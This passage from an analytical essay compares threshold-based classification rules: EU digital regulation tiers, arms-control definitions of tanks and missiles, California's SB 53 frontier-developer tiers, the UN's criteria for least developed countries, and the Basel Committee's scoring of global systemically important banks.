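No AI assistant is on the list of 23 services, although "virtual assistants" have been one of the ten types from the start. The nearest case is under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to users. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that act. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the figure for ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.

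A service that counts as a search engine or online platform needs only 45 million users to fall into the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Under the Digital Markets Act, 45 million users is one condition among several, and the service must have had that many for three years. A fast-growing service can therefore enter the Digital Services Act's strictest tier long before it is presumed to qualify under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission could apply the Digital Markets Act sooner by finding that a durable position is foreseeable, but it would have to make that case itself.

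The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) found the Digital Markets Act fit for purpose and in no need of revision, but named AI and cloud computing as areas that need particular attention. Many respondents had wanted to extend the Act's obligations to both, according to Tech Policy Press's *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Commission can change how it counts users without new legislation, but Article 3 does not let it change the thresholds in the same way. For now, where the thresholds suit a service badly, the Commission will have to rely on individual investigations.

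### Battle tanks

Arms-control negotiators have used all-of definitions for objects that need two features to be dangerous. For example, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited each side to 20,000 battle tanks and used an all-of definition of a battle tank. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

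Under Article II, a battle tank is a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later also count if they meet all the other criteria. Weight serves as a rough measure of armour. The treaty was meant to remove the capacity for surprise attack and large-scale offensives, which require vehicles that can both survive fire as they advance and destroy what is in front of them.

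If the definition had used "or" instead of "and", it would have covered many other vehicles. Armoured recovery vehicles, which tow damaged tanks off the battlefield, can weigh far more than 16.5 tonnes but have no large gun. Self-propelled howitzers have large guns, but the treaty already counted them as artillery. Each of these vehicles would have counted towards the limit of 20,000 tanks, so an army at the limit would have had to give up a tank to keep a recovery vehicle. For the warships in the Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, either heavy weight or a large gun was reason enough for concern.

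An all-of definition leaves out anything that barely misses one threshold. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank with a 76-millimetre gun, weighed only about 14 tonnes, so it was not a battle tank under the treaty. The negotiators covered such vehicles with a separate category, the "heavy armament combat vehicle", which needed a gun of at least 75 millimetres but only had to weigh at least 6 tonnes. Each side could have no more than 1,500 of them. This is neater than lowering the weight threshold for tanks, because it leaves the tank category unchanged.

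The treaty also defined unladen weight to exclude fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks attached to the outside of a vehicle). Without that rule, the same vehicle could have moved in and out of the class depending on what it carried.

### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, set up in 1987, is a political commitment among supplier states to limit exports of missiles and their parts. It is not a treaty. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting them.

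Both figures are based on the weapon the founders feared most. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was a strategically important distance even in a compact region. A rocket that can lift a tonne but flies only 40 kilometres is battlefield artillery. A reconnaissance drone may fly thousands of kilometres with a 100-kilogram camera, but it could not carry such a warhead.

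A missile falls within Category I only if it can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres on the same flight. A missile that can carry 500 kilograms for only 200 kilometres, or 250 kilograms for 350 kilometres, meets each threshold on a different flight, so it is outside the category. It would be included if the rule listed maximum payload and maximum range as separate indicators. The Digital Markets Act similarly requires the end users and the business users to belong to the same service.

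The tank and missile rules treat designs that fall just short of a threshold differently, because a missile can trade range for payload, while a tank cannot trade weight for firepower. A missile that its maker describes as carrying 480 kilograms for 2,000 kilometres misses the payload threshold, but it would easily meet both the payload and range thresholds with another 20 kilograms on board and a slightly shorter flight. Governments applying the regime are meant to account for this trade-off, so the missile belongs in Category I. A 16-tonne vehicle, however, stays outside the battle-tank class even if its gun is far above 75 millimetres.

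An all-of rule also works only while the danger requires both features. In the early 1990s the regime's members widened their aim from nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological ones, which can be much lighter than a crude nuclear warhead, so a payload threshold of 500 kilograms no longer made sense for these weapons. The members kept the two-part test for nuclear weapons but added rockets and drones with a range of 300 kilometres to the less strict Category II, whatever their payload. They also agreed to apply the strong presumption against export to any missile they judged to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

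### Compute and revenue in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must both meet that compute threshold and have had gross revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

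Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

The revenue test leaves out a well-funded start-up that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP but has few customers. A laboratory that is funded by investors and does not release its models could stay out of the upper tier for years, however capable those models were. Counting affiliates' revenue solves this problem only for a laboratory that belongs to a richer group.

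The usual reason for the exemption is to spare smaller companies. Anthropic, an AI developer that endorsed the bill, argued that these companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary regulatory burdens. The first point does little to justify a revenue test, because the compute threshold already excludes companies without powerful models. The second is stronger in principle, but training at this scale is expensive. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. A company that can raise that much can probably afford to write a safety framework, though continuing to carry it out would cost more.

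SB 53 combines its indicators for a different reason than the tank and missile definitions do. A vehicle with a gun but no armour is not a battle tank, but a highly capable model is no less dangerous because its developer earns little. Compute is a proxy for the danger, and revenue is a proxy for the developer's ability to bear the duties. Requiring both leaves out some dangerous cases in order to protect small companies. A legislature may reasonably choose this, but it should do so knowingly.

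California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation might then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that contains the revenue test.

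## The two-of-three rule for least developed countries

The UN uses an all-of rule to decide which countries may join its list of least developed countries, and normally a two-of-three rule to decide which may leave.

The list dates from 1971. Guillaumont recounts in *The Rationale of the Least Developed Countries Category over Half a Century* that it began with 25 countries and was meant to win special support for poor countries with severe handicaps inherited from the past. It had no exit rule until the UN Committee for Development Policy introduced one in 1991. Botswana became the first country to leave in 1994, and only eight more had left by the end of November 2026.

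### The criteria and their thresholds

The Committee reviews the list every three years against three criteria. The income criterion is a three-year average of gross national income per head. The human assets index gives equal weight to six indicators: under-five mortality, maternal mortality, stunting (children who are too short for their age), completion of lower secondary school, the balance between girls and boys in completing it, and adult literacy.

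The economic and environmental vulnerability index gives equal weight to eight indicators. Four are economic: dependence on farming, remoteness, concentration of exports and instability of exports. The other four are the share of people living on low-lying coasts, the share living in drylands, the instability of farm output, and the number of disaster victims.

UN DESA's *The Least Developed Country Category* (2024) gives these thresholds for the 2024 review:

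| Criterion | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |

A country can join after passing the entry test at one review, but it must normally pass the exit test at two successive reviews to leave. The Committee may then recommend its exit to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which refers the matter to the General Assembly. A preparatory period of three to five years follows, so a country normally leaves at least six years after first passing the exit test.

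The income threshold for entry is the three-year average of the World Bank's line for low-income countries, and the exit threshold is 20% higher. The Committee considers purchasing power a better basis for comparing incomes, but it uses the World Bank's conversion to dollars because the thresholds depend on the Bank's classification.

The Committee used to set the thresholds for the two indices relative to other poor countries' scores. In 2015 it kept them at their 2012 values, which made exit easier as scores improved across the developing world. Drabo and Guillaumont (2018), in *Graduation from the category of least developed countries*, calculate that Bhutan, Nepal and Solomon Islands would not have qualified for exit in 2015 under the earlier method.

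A change in an index's definition can have a similar effect. Bangladesh's vulnerability score rose from 23.2 at the 2009 review to 32.4 in 2012, just above the exit threshold of 32, so it failed the test. But when Drabo and Guillaumont applied the 2006 definition throughout, they found that the score had fallen from 23.5 in 2006 to 19.1 in 2012.

### Leaving on income alone

A country can also qualify to leave on income alone if its income is far above the normal exit threshold. The income-only threshold was twice the normal one when the exception began in 2005 and was still twice at the 2021 review, for which UN DESA's *The LDC category* (2021) lists thresholds of $2,444 and $1,222. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) records the decision to raise the multiple to three, which is why sources disagree on it. At the 2024 review,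 the income-only threshold was $3,912.

The increase did not change which countries qualified in 2024. Bangladesh, Kiribati, Djibouti and Tuvalu were the only listed countries with more than twice the normal exit income, and all four passed at least two criteria anyway.

The income-only exception is a strong form of compensation, because a high enough income makes up for failing both other criteria. This is risky because income can fall, as it did in Angola, an oil exporter. Angola qualified to leave on income alone in 2012 and 2015, and the General Assembly scheduled its exit for 2021 but later postponed it. By the 2024 review its income was $2,027 a head, too low to pass even the old income-only test. Its human assets score of 55.2 and vulnerability score of 38.5 were still poor enough to meet the entry thresholds. Equatorial Guinea, another oil exporter, did leave on income alone, in 2017.

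A higher multiple protects against a fall in a country's income but does not show whether that income will last, so the Committee also considers its sustainability. Under the 2023 review, the exception applies only if the country's failure on the other criteria does not result from external structural factors.

### What keeps countries on the list

At the 2018 review, 31 of the 47 listed countries no longer met the entry test, but the General Assembly had decided to remove only two, Vanuatu and Angola. Drabo and Guillaumont calculated how many countries would have been in the process of leaving the list if the UN had dropped its various conditions. The table gives their results beside a similar count for 2024, based on values published by the UN Committee for Development Policy.

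| Conditions for exit | 2018 (47 countries) | 2024 (45 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Exit already decided | 2 | 5 |
| Exit test passed at two successive reviews, with no further decision needed | 9 | 12 |
| Exit test passed at one review | 12 | 15 |
| As above, but with exit thresholds equal to entry thresholds | 15 | 22 |
| Exit test passed at one review on only one criterion | 25 | 24 |
| One criterion, with exit thresholds equal to entry thresholds | 31 | 33 |

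In 2018, applying the criteria mechanically would have added seven countries to the two already leaving. Four of the seven were still waiting because the Committee had recommended their exit only that year: Bhutan, Kiribati, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Solomon Islands. Tuvalu had been waiting since 2012, and the Committee had deferred its decisions on Nepal and Timor-Leste. Also dropping the second review would have added Bangladesh, Laos and Myanmar, which had just qualified for the first time.

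The next two rows show how different rules would have changed the group of 12. Removing the gap between the entry and exit thresholds would have added only Cambodia, Lesotho and Togo. Keeping the gap but requiring one criterion instead of two would have added 13 countries: those three and ten others, including Djibouti, Haiti and Uganda. The two-criteria condition therefore held back far more countries than the gap did. Dropping both conditions would have allowed all 31 countries that no longer met the entry test to leave.

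The two-criteria condition still mattered more in 2024, but by a much smaller margin. Dropping it would have added nine countries to the 15 that qualified, while removing the gap between thresholds would have added seven. Five of these seven had human assets scores between the entry threshold of 60 and the exit threshold of 66: Haiti, Lesotho, Mauritania, Timor-Leste and Togo. The effect of a gap depends on how many countries are in it, so the 2018 results do not give a fixed ranking of the conditions.

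### Preventing repeated exit and re-entry

The two-criteria condition also made the list more stable. Drabo and Guillaumont point out that Yemen did not meet the entry criterion for income in 1991, 1997, 2012 and 2015, but met it again at the reviews in between. If missing one entry threshold had been enough to leave, Yemen could have left and rejoined repeatedly without any lasting change in its economy.

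Requiring two successive reviews would have prevented some of these reversals but not all. Djibouti did not meet the entry criterion for income in 1994 or 1997, met it in 2000 and did not meet it in 2003. Under a one-criterion rule that required two successive reviews, it would have qualified to leave in 1997 and met the test for rejoining in 2000.

A gap between the entry and exit thresholds would not have been enough to prevent re-entry. Drabo and Guillaumont name nine countries, including Laos, Liberia and Madagascar, that passed an exit threshold on one criterion and later met the full entry test again. Among countries that missed at least two entry thresholds, only Lesotho later met all three again. Drabo and Guillaumont conclude that the two-criteria condition did more than the gap to prevent re-entry.

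This is good evidence that the condition keeps the list stable. The drawback is that listed countries can keep benefits that an unlisted country with the same scores could not obtain. In 2018, 19 listed countries were in this position, meeting neither the entry test nor the exit test, and there were still 18 in the 2024 figures.

The same asymmetry makes it hard for a country to return if conditions worsen after it leaves. Timor-Leste passed the exit test in 2015 and 2018, but the Committee deferred its decision, and by 2024 the country passed only on income. Zambia, which had passed the exit test in 2021, passed only on human assets in 2024. Neither could have rejoined if it had already left, because both had incomes and human assets scores above the entry thresholds. The difficulty of reversing a mistaken exit is a further reason to require more than one sign of progress.

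### Which pairs of criteria lead to exit

The two-of-three rule allows three pairs of criteria, but in practice countries have mainly used one pair. The 15 countries that qualified in 2024 divide as follows.

| Exit criteria passed | Countries |
|---|---|
| All three | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar |
| Income and human assets | Comoros, Djibouti, Kiribati, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu |
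| Human assets and vulnerability | Nepal, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda |
| Income and vulnerability | None |

Every country that qualified met the human assets criterion, although the two-of-three rule gave that criterion no formal priority. On these data, the rule therefore gave the same result as the nested rule "human assets and (income or vulnerability)". Only Gambia and Zambia met the human assets criterion alone.

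Five of the seven countries in the second row are small island states. Tuvalu had an income of $6,830 per person and a human assets score of 92.9, but its vulnerability score was 50.8, far above the exit threshold of 32. Drabo and Guillaumont report that most of the small island states that qualified to leave over the 15 years to 2018 were reluctant to do so and cited their vulnerability.

Some critics have proposed requiring countries to pass the vulnerability test before leaving the category. In 2024 this would have cut the number of countries qualifying to leave from 15 to 8, excluding the seven in the second row. Guillaumont objects that it would widen the difference between the entry and exit rules and increase the number of countries that meet neither.

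The Committee accepts that Kiribati and Tuvalu need special and lasting support against climate change, but says that this should come from outside the measures for least developed countries. It also warns that keeping them on the list for too long could damage the credibility of the category. Separating the two kinds of support is reasonable, but it does little for a government that would lose its benefits before any replacement was available.

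The Committee limits how far passing two criteria can make up for failing the third. Under its 2023 review, a highly vulnerable country should not be recommended to leave the category unless it passes the other two criteria by "sufficiently high margins". The same applies to countries with very low human assets or low income. The review does not quantify these margins.

The 2024 decisions suggest that the Committee applies this condition flexibly. Djibouti exceeded the human assets threshold by only 0.9 points and had the second-highest vulnerability score on the list. The Committee still recommended its exit because it was well above the income threshold and its government was strongly committed to leaving.

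Senegal and Comoros are harder to explain from the figures alone. Comoros did better on all three criteria.

| Country | Income per head | Human assets | Vulnerability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | $1,558 | 66.7 | 42.3 | Exit recommended |
| Comoros | $1,603 | 68.7 | 37.0 | Decision deferred |

The Committee deferred Comoros because it doubted that the country could sustain its progress, and the country's government shared that doubt. Senegal's government, by contrast, had made leaving the list part of its national development plan. These may be good reasons to treat the two countries differently, but they come from the Committee's judgement, not the two-of-three rule.

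In 2015 Nepal became the first country to qualify by passing the exit tests on human assets and vulnerability while its income was still below the exit threshold. It did so again in 2018, and in 2024 its income of $1,300 was $6 short of the threshold. Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda also qualified this way in 2024, although Rwanda and Uganda were still poor enough to meet the entry threshold for income.

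Countries this poor can qualify to leave the category because it was never meant to cover all poor countries. The Committee defines its members as low-income countries with the most severe structural impediments to sustainable development. A country that still has a low income but no longer has those impediments falls outside that definition.

### Do the handicaps reinforce each other?

The number of criteria a country should have to overcome to leave the category depends partly on why the UN requires all three for entry. Guillaumont (2018), in *Reforming the criteria for identifying Least Developed Countries*, traces the requirement to the idea of a poverty trap. On this view, weak human assets and a weak economic structure do much more harm together than separately, and the two combined keep a poor country poor. A country with only one of these handicaps may grow slowly but is not caught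 in the trap.

This reasoning supports an all-of rule for entry. It also implies that a country escapes the trap once it overcomes either handicap. Guillaumont therefore argues that the logical exit rule, symmetric with the entry rule, would have let a country leave when it stopped meeting one criterion by a sufficient margin. The UN required a country to stop meeting two, to reduce the risk of countries leaving too early.

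This argument is weakest in assuming that each handicap does most of its harm in combination with the other. Guillaumont himself later called this assumption debatable, especially for recent decades. He and Drabo estimated how growth in income per head varied with initial income, human assets and vulnerability in 73 developing countries between 1970 and 2010. Weak human assets and high vulnerability were each associated with slower growth. But they added the two effects together in their equation, without a term for the combination, so they could not test whether either handicap does more harm when the other is present.

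If each handicap can hold a country back separately, there is more reason to require progress on both before exit, but less reason to keep a poor country with only one severe handicap off the list. The same theory of development therefore cannot easily justify both the strict entry rule and the strict exit rule. The better defence of the difference is practical, since it makes the list more stable and guards against exits that would be hard to reverse.

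Guillaumont proposes merging the two handicaps into one composite score. A country would join if it had both low income and a high handicap score. It would leave under a two-of-two rule, when it failed both criteria by a sufficient margin, or when its income alone was high enough.

He recommends a quadratic average for the merged score, so that the worse handicap counts for more. If h is the shortfall in human assets (100 minus the index) and v is the vulnerability score, the merged score is

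√((h² + v²) / 2)

For example, in the 2024 figures Tuvalu has a small human assets shortfall of 7.1 and a high vulnerability score of 50.8, while Tanzania's scores are more even, at 31.9 and 29.5. An ordinary average gives 29.0 for Tuvalu and 30.7 for Tanzania, so Tanzania appears worse off. The quadratic average reverses the order, giving 36.3 for Tuvalu and 30.7 for Tanzania. A geometric average of scores for which higher is better, such as human assets and income, would also limit how far a strong score can offset a weak one.

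Using 2018 data, Guillaumont found that Kiribati and Tuvalu would have failed the exit test on the merged score but qualified through the income exception, which then required an income of twice the normal threshold. The exception now requires three times the threshold, so on 2024 incomes Tuvalu would qualify through it but Kiribati would not. The proposal would therefore meet part of the small islands' complaint without letting vulnerability alone block a country's exit.

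### The postponements of 2026

Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave the least developed country category on 24 November 2026. On 29 October the General Assembly postponed their exits to 24 November 2029. According to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026), the Assembly adopted the resolution by voice vote and no country spoke against it.

In 2024 Bangladesh passed all three criteria, with an income more than twice the exit threshold and the lowest vulnerability score of any listed country. It had first qualified in 2018 and expected to leave the category in 2024, but the UN gave it two more years because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2026, within days of taking office, a new government asked for another three years. The Committee supported the request, and the Economic and Social Council sent it to the General Assembly in July.

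Trade was an important reason Bangladesh wanted more time. Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* reports that 73% of the country's exports benefit from preferences for least developed countries, and that exporters would have faced an average tariff of 12.5% without the postponement. None of the three exit criteria measures how much a country depends on the benefits it would lose, so a country can pass all three comfortably and still find leaving expensive.

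The resolution cited conflict, disruption to energy supplies, uncertainty in world trade and long-standing domestic weaknesses. It also noted the Committee's view that Bangladesh's recent political transition deserved consideration, although the existing framework does not recognise domestic transitions as grounds for more time. The UN therefore delayed the result of its exit test and also made an exception to its rules on preparation.

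Nepal was in a weaker position under the criteria, since it had not met the income threshold in 2024. Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports that Nepal cited climate-related disasters, political transitions, and disruptions to trade and tourism. Both governments argued that meeting the thresholds did not prove they were ready to lose the benefits. The Committee recommended tying the extra time to specific reforms with deadlines.

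Laos left the list on schedule on 24 November 2026, after a five-year preparatory period, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*. Laos had passed all three exit criteria in 2024, each by a smaller margin than Bangladesh.

Laos left the category despite weak public finances. The World Bank estimates that in 2025 its public debt was 87% of gross domestic product and interest took 16% of government spending, more than health and education combined. No one could have predicted from the criteria alone that Laos would leave while Bangladesh stayed.

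The General Assembly delayed the exit of Bangladesh and Nepal without changing their eligibility. Both still count as preparing to leave, but they keep their membership and its benefits until 2029. In a treaty where tiers determine duties, a power to delay the effect of a classification could matter as much as a power to change it.

The next review is due in 2027, when Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda could qualify for the second time. IISD's *Ahead of Major Summits, UN Calls for Recommitment to SDGs* reports that in February 2026 the Committee re-examined the criteria for that review.

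### The Alkire-Foster method as the general form

The UN's entry rule is a special case of Alkire and Foster's method, which counts a person as poor if they have at least k shortfalls. If the indicators have different weights, k is instead the minimum total weight of the shortfalls.

The method also measures how widespread and how broad poverty is. The headcount ratio H is the share of people who are poor. The intensity A is the average share of indicators on which poor people fall short. Multiplying the two gives the adjusted headcount ratio:

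M₀ = H × A

The table applies the same calculation to the Committee's published figures for the 45 listed countries in 2024. A country counts as falling short on an indicator if it meets the UN's entry threshold, and the three criteria have equal weight.

| k | Countries counted | H | A | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

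Only 12 of the 45 countries would qualify under the UN's entry rule (k = 3) if they were not already members. Lowering k to 2 would nearly double that number. Average intensity rises with k because a stricter rule leaves only countries with more shortfalls.

M₀ also reflects changes that don't affect the headcount. At k = 2, Gambia counts because of its low income and high vulnerability. If its human assets score also fell below 60, the headcount would remain 23, but M₀ would rise slightly because Gambia would have a third shortfall.

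Unequal weights can make low income a requirement. If income has a weight of 1/2, the two handicaps have 1/4 each, and k is 3/4, a country qualifies only if it has low income and at least one handicap. The Committee's definition of the category is similar but requires both handicaps. The weighted rule selects 22 countries, which are all those selected by the equal-weight rule with k = 2 except Angola, whose income is too high.

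The choice of k also determines which shortfalls the measure excludes, because the method counts only the shortfalls of those it classifies as poor. Kiribati has the sixth-highest vulnerability score on the list, but vulnerability is its only shortfall, so at k = 2 it adds nothing to M₀, however exposed it may be to rising seas.

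## Composite scores and the ranking of global banks

While the UN counts thresholds to classify poor countries, bank regulators use a composite score to rank the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, designed the method after the financial crisis that began in 2007. During the crisis, governments had rescued banks whose failure could have spread across borders. A bank that scores high enough is classified as a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so its members must write the requirements into their own rules.

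### From indicators to capital

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Global systemically important banks*, weights five categories equally and divides them into 13 indicators.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weights in the whole score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 20% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims across borders 10%, liabilities across borders 10% |
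| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms 6.67%, liabilities to them 6.67%, securities issued 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients 6.67%, payments 6.67%, underwriting 3.33%, trading volume 3.33% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 6.67%, assets without observable prices 6.67%, certain securities held for trading or sale 6.67% |

Each indicator score is the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the formula is

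indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for the sample

A bank with 3% of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. Each category score combines the bank's weighted indicator scores for that category. The composite score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

The sample follows an any-of rule: it includes the 75 largest banks, any bank that was a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) the year before, and any bank that a national supervisor adds. The cut-off score is 130, and the Basel Committee divides the scale above it into buckets 100 points wide. The surcharges in the Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* are percentages of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Banks must meet them with common equity, the capital that takes losses first.

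| Bucket | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The step into the fifth bucket is twice as large as the others. The Committee keeps an empty bucket at the top to discourage the largest banks from growing more important, and it will add another if a bank enters the fifth.

Sorting banks into buckets brings back the abrupt thresholds that a continuous score could avoid. A bank with a score of 329.4 is rounded down to 329 and must hold additional capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, while a bank with a score of 329.6 is rounded up to 330 and must hold 2.0%. If each has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the second must hold €2.5 billion more capital than the first. Banks near a boundary therefore have a reason to shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year,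 a practice that the Basel Committee (2026) addressed in amendments published in October.

In *Global systemically important banks* (2013), the Basel Committee preferred indicators to statistical models of how losses spread between banks, because such models were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. Indicators are also easier to check. Each large bank publishes its own figures and the Committee publishes the totals, so anyone can recalculate a score. The choice of categories and weights still rests on the Committee's judgement.

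### Why the Committee capped one category

The Committee limits the substitutability score to 500 before it averages the categories. An invented bank shows the effect.

| Category | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 350 | 350 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 300 | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 200 | 200 |
| Complexity | 250 | 250 |
| Substitutability | 900 | 500 |
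| **Average** | **400** | **320** |

The cap moves the bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2. Substitutability has a stated weight of 20%, but it contributes 900 of the 2,000 points in the column, or 45%, without the cap and still contributes 31% with it.

The Committee had weighted the categories equally, but when it tested its method on three years of data, this category had more effect than intended on banks that dominated payments, underwriting and custody. A few firms hold very large shares of these markets, so their scores in this category can far exceed their scores in the others.

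A smaller example makes the mechanism easier to see. Four banks compete in two markets, and the score gives each market half the weight.

| Bank | Share of market A | Share of market B | Average | Score after adjusting for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 28% | 5% | 16.5 | 12.7 |
| X | 26% | 10% | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Y | 24% | 15% | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Z | 22% | 70% | 46.0 | 12.5 |

The banks' order by average share is the same as their order in market B and the reverse of their order in market A, because their shares of A differ too little to change the ranking. If all four banks had 25% of A, that market would have no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

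One remedy is to divide each category by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, before combining them. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2019) propose this for the Basel score in *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring*, arguing that the existing method distorts how much capital regulators require from each bank. The last column of the table applies the same adjustment and adds the results. This gives the two markets comparable influence, but it puts W ahead of Z even though Z has 70% of market B. If customers would struggle to replace a dominant bank, a regulator should want to detect Z's lead, so equal influence is not always the right aim. The Committee would need to decide how much a dominant position should count before choosing a statistical correction.

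The cap is a cruder remedy because a bank whose substitutability score is above 500 can double its custody business without adding a point, so the framework no longer discourages that growth. The cap also prevents substitutability from making any bank a G-SIB by itself. A firm that handled all the sample's custody, payments, underwriting and trading but scored zero elsewhere would receive 500 / 5 = 100 points, 30 below the cut-off. Without the cap, a 6.5% share of those markets would be enough to reach the cut-off. Supervisors could still add such a firm by judgement.

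In 2013 the Committee expected to reconsider the cap at its first three-year review. It later split underwriting's weight to make room for trading volume and promised to look for alternatives that would let it remove the cap. The cap was still in the Basel text in August 2026.

Because the indicators overlap, some also have more influence than their weights suggest. A large bank will usually have more foreign claims, payments and derivatives than a small one, so size affects the other four categories as well as its own. The numerical conditions in the Digital Markets Act are also biased towards absolute size, but a company must meet all of them.

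### Scores that depend on other banks

Each indicator is a bank's share of a total, so the bank's score can change while its business stays the same. The Committee publishes the totals every year, and the table compares two years. The last column shows how much the indicator score fell for a bank whose own amount did not change.

| Indicator | Total, end-2013 (€ billion) | Total, end-2024 (€ billion) | Fall in a static bank's score |
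|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 66,313 | 112,282 | 41% |
| Assets in custody | 100,012 | 227,864 | 56% |
| Privately traded derivatives | 639,988 | 715,872 | 11% |
| Assets without observable prices | 595 | 756 | 21% |

A bank with €1 trillion of exposures would have scored 151 for size in 2013 and 89 in 2024. Some of the growth in total exposures came from inflation and changes in the sample, but the effect on the bank's score is the same.

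Exchange rates can also change scores, because the Committee converts all amounts into euros. If American banks hold 30% of every total and the dollar rises by 10%, the totals grow by 3%. A eurozone bank that scored 335 then falls to 325 and moves down a bucket, while an American bank that scored 310 rises to 331 and moves up one. The example assumes that each bank does all its business in its home currency and that neither reaches the cap.

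The Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, the scores of every bank in the sample change, because each bank's figures are part of the total. These corrections have not usually been large enough to move a bank between buckets.

Because the scores are shares, they add up to 10,000 across all the banks in the sample, apart from the effects of the cap and rounding. If every bank halved its exposures, derivatives and payments, all the scores would stay the same, although the failure of any one bank would probably do less damage. The method can therefore rank banks against each other, but it cannot detect a change in the danger from the system as a whole. The fixed total also limits the size of the class, since no more than about 77 banks could reach a cut-off of 130 at once.

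The Committee originally planned to hold the totals fixed until its first three-year review, to give banks an absolute target. It abandoned this plan because it could not adequately remove the effect of exchange rates, and because a large update every three years could suddenly change a bank's score. Annual updates spread these changes out, but a bank cannot know its next score from its own plans alone.

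### Supervisory judgement and the European exception

Supervisors can override the score, but the Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases. They may use additional indicators or evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring. They must document their reasons and consider only the effect of a bank's failure, not its probability.

The standard of proof depends on who proposes the change. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for supervisors from other countries. The Committee explains the difference by its role in setting minimum standards, which accounts for the rule on home supervisors better than the rule on foreign ones. A more convincing reason is that a government may want to favour its own banks and burden their foreign competitors, and the rules make both harder.

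The most important use of judgement concerns the European banking union, where the EU supervises large banks and handles bank failures centrally. Under the ordinary method, a French bank's loan to an Italian company is a cross-border claim. Since 2022 the Committee has calculated a second set of scores that treats business within the banking union as domestic, and supervisors can use these scores to move a bank to a lower bucket. *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026) reports the effect on one bank. If a bank scored 600 for cross-jurisdictional activity, halving that score would cut its composite score by 60 points, more than half the width of a bucket.

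The argument for this treatment is that the Committee measures cross-border activity partly because authorities in several countries find it hard to coordinate when a bank fails, and a single authority eases this difficulty. The argument against it is that the Committee's own principles bar supervisors from considering how good a jurisdiction's arrangements for failing banks are. A well-prepared country outside the banking union gets no comparable reduction. A bank's failure could also spread from France to Italy even if one authority managed it.

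Critics can also object to the procedure, since an adjustment made by judgement is harder to check than one written into the formula. In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body endorsed a review of the method's governance and transparency (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Two months later the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consult on whether to write the banking-union treatment into the framework. The consultation on the G-SIB method opened on 16 October. Moving the exception into the rules would make it more predictable but would not answer the objection that it favours one group of banks.

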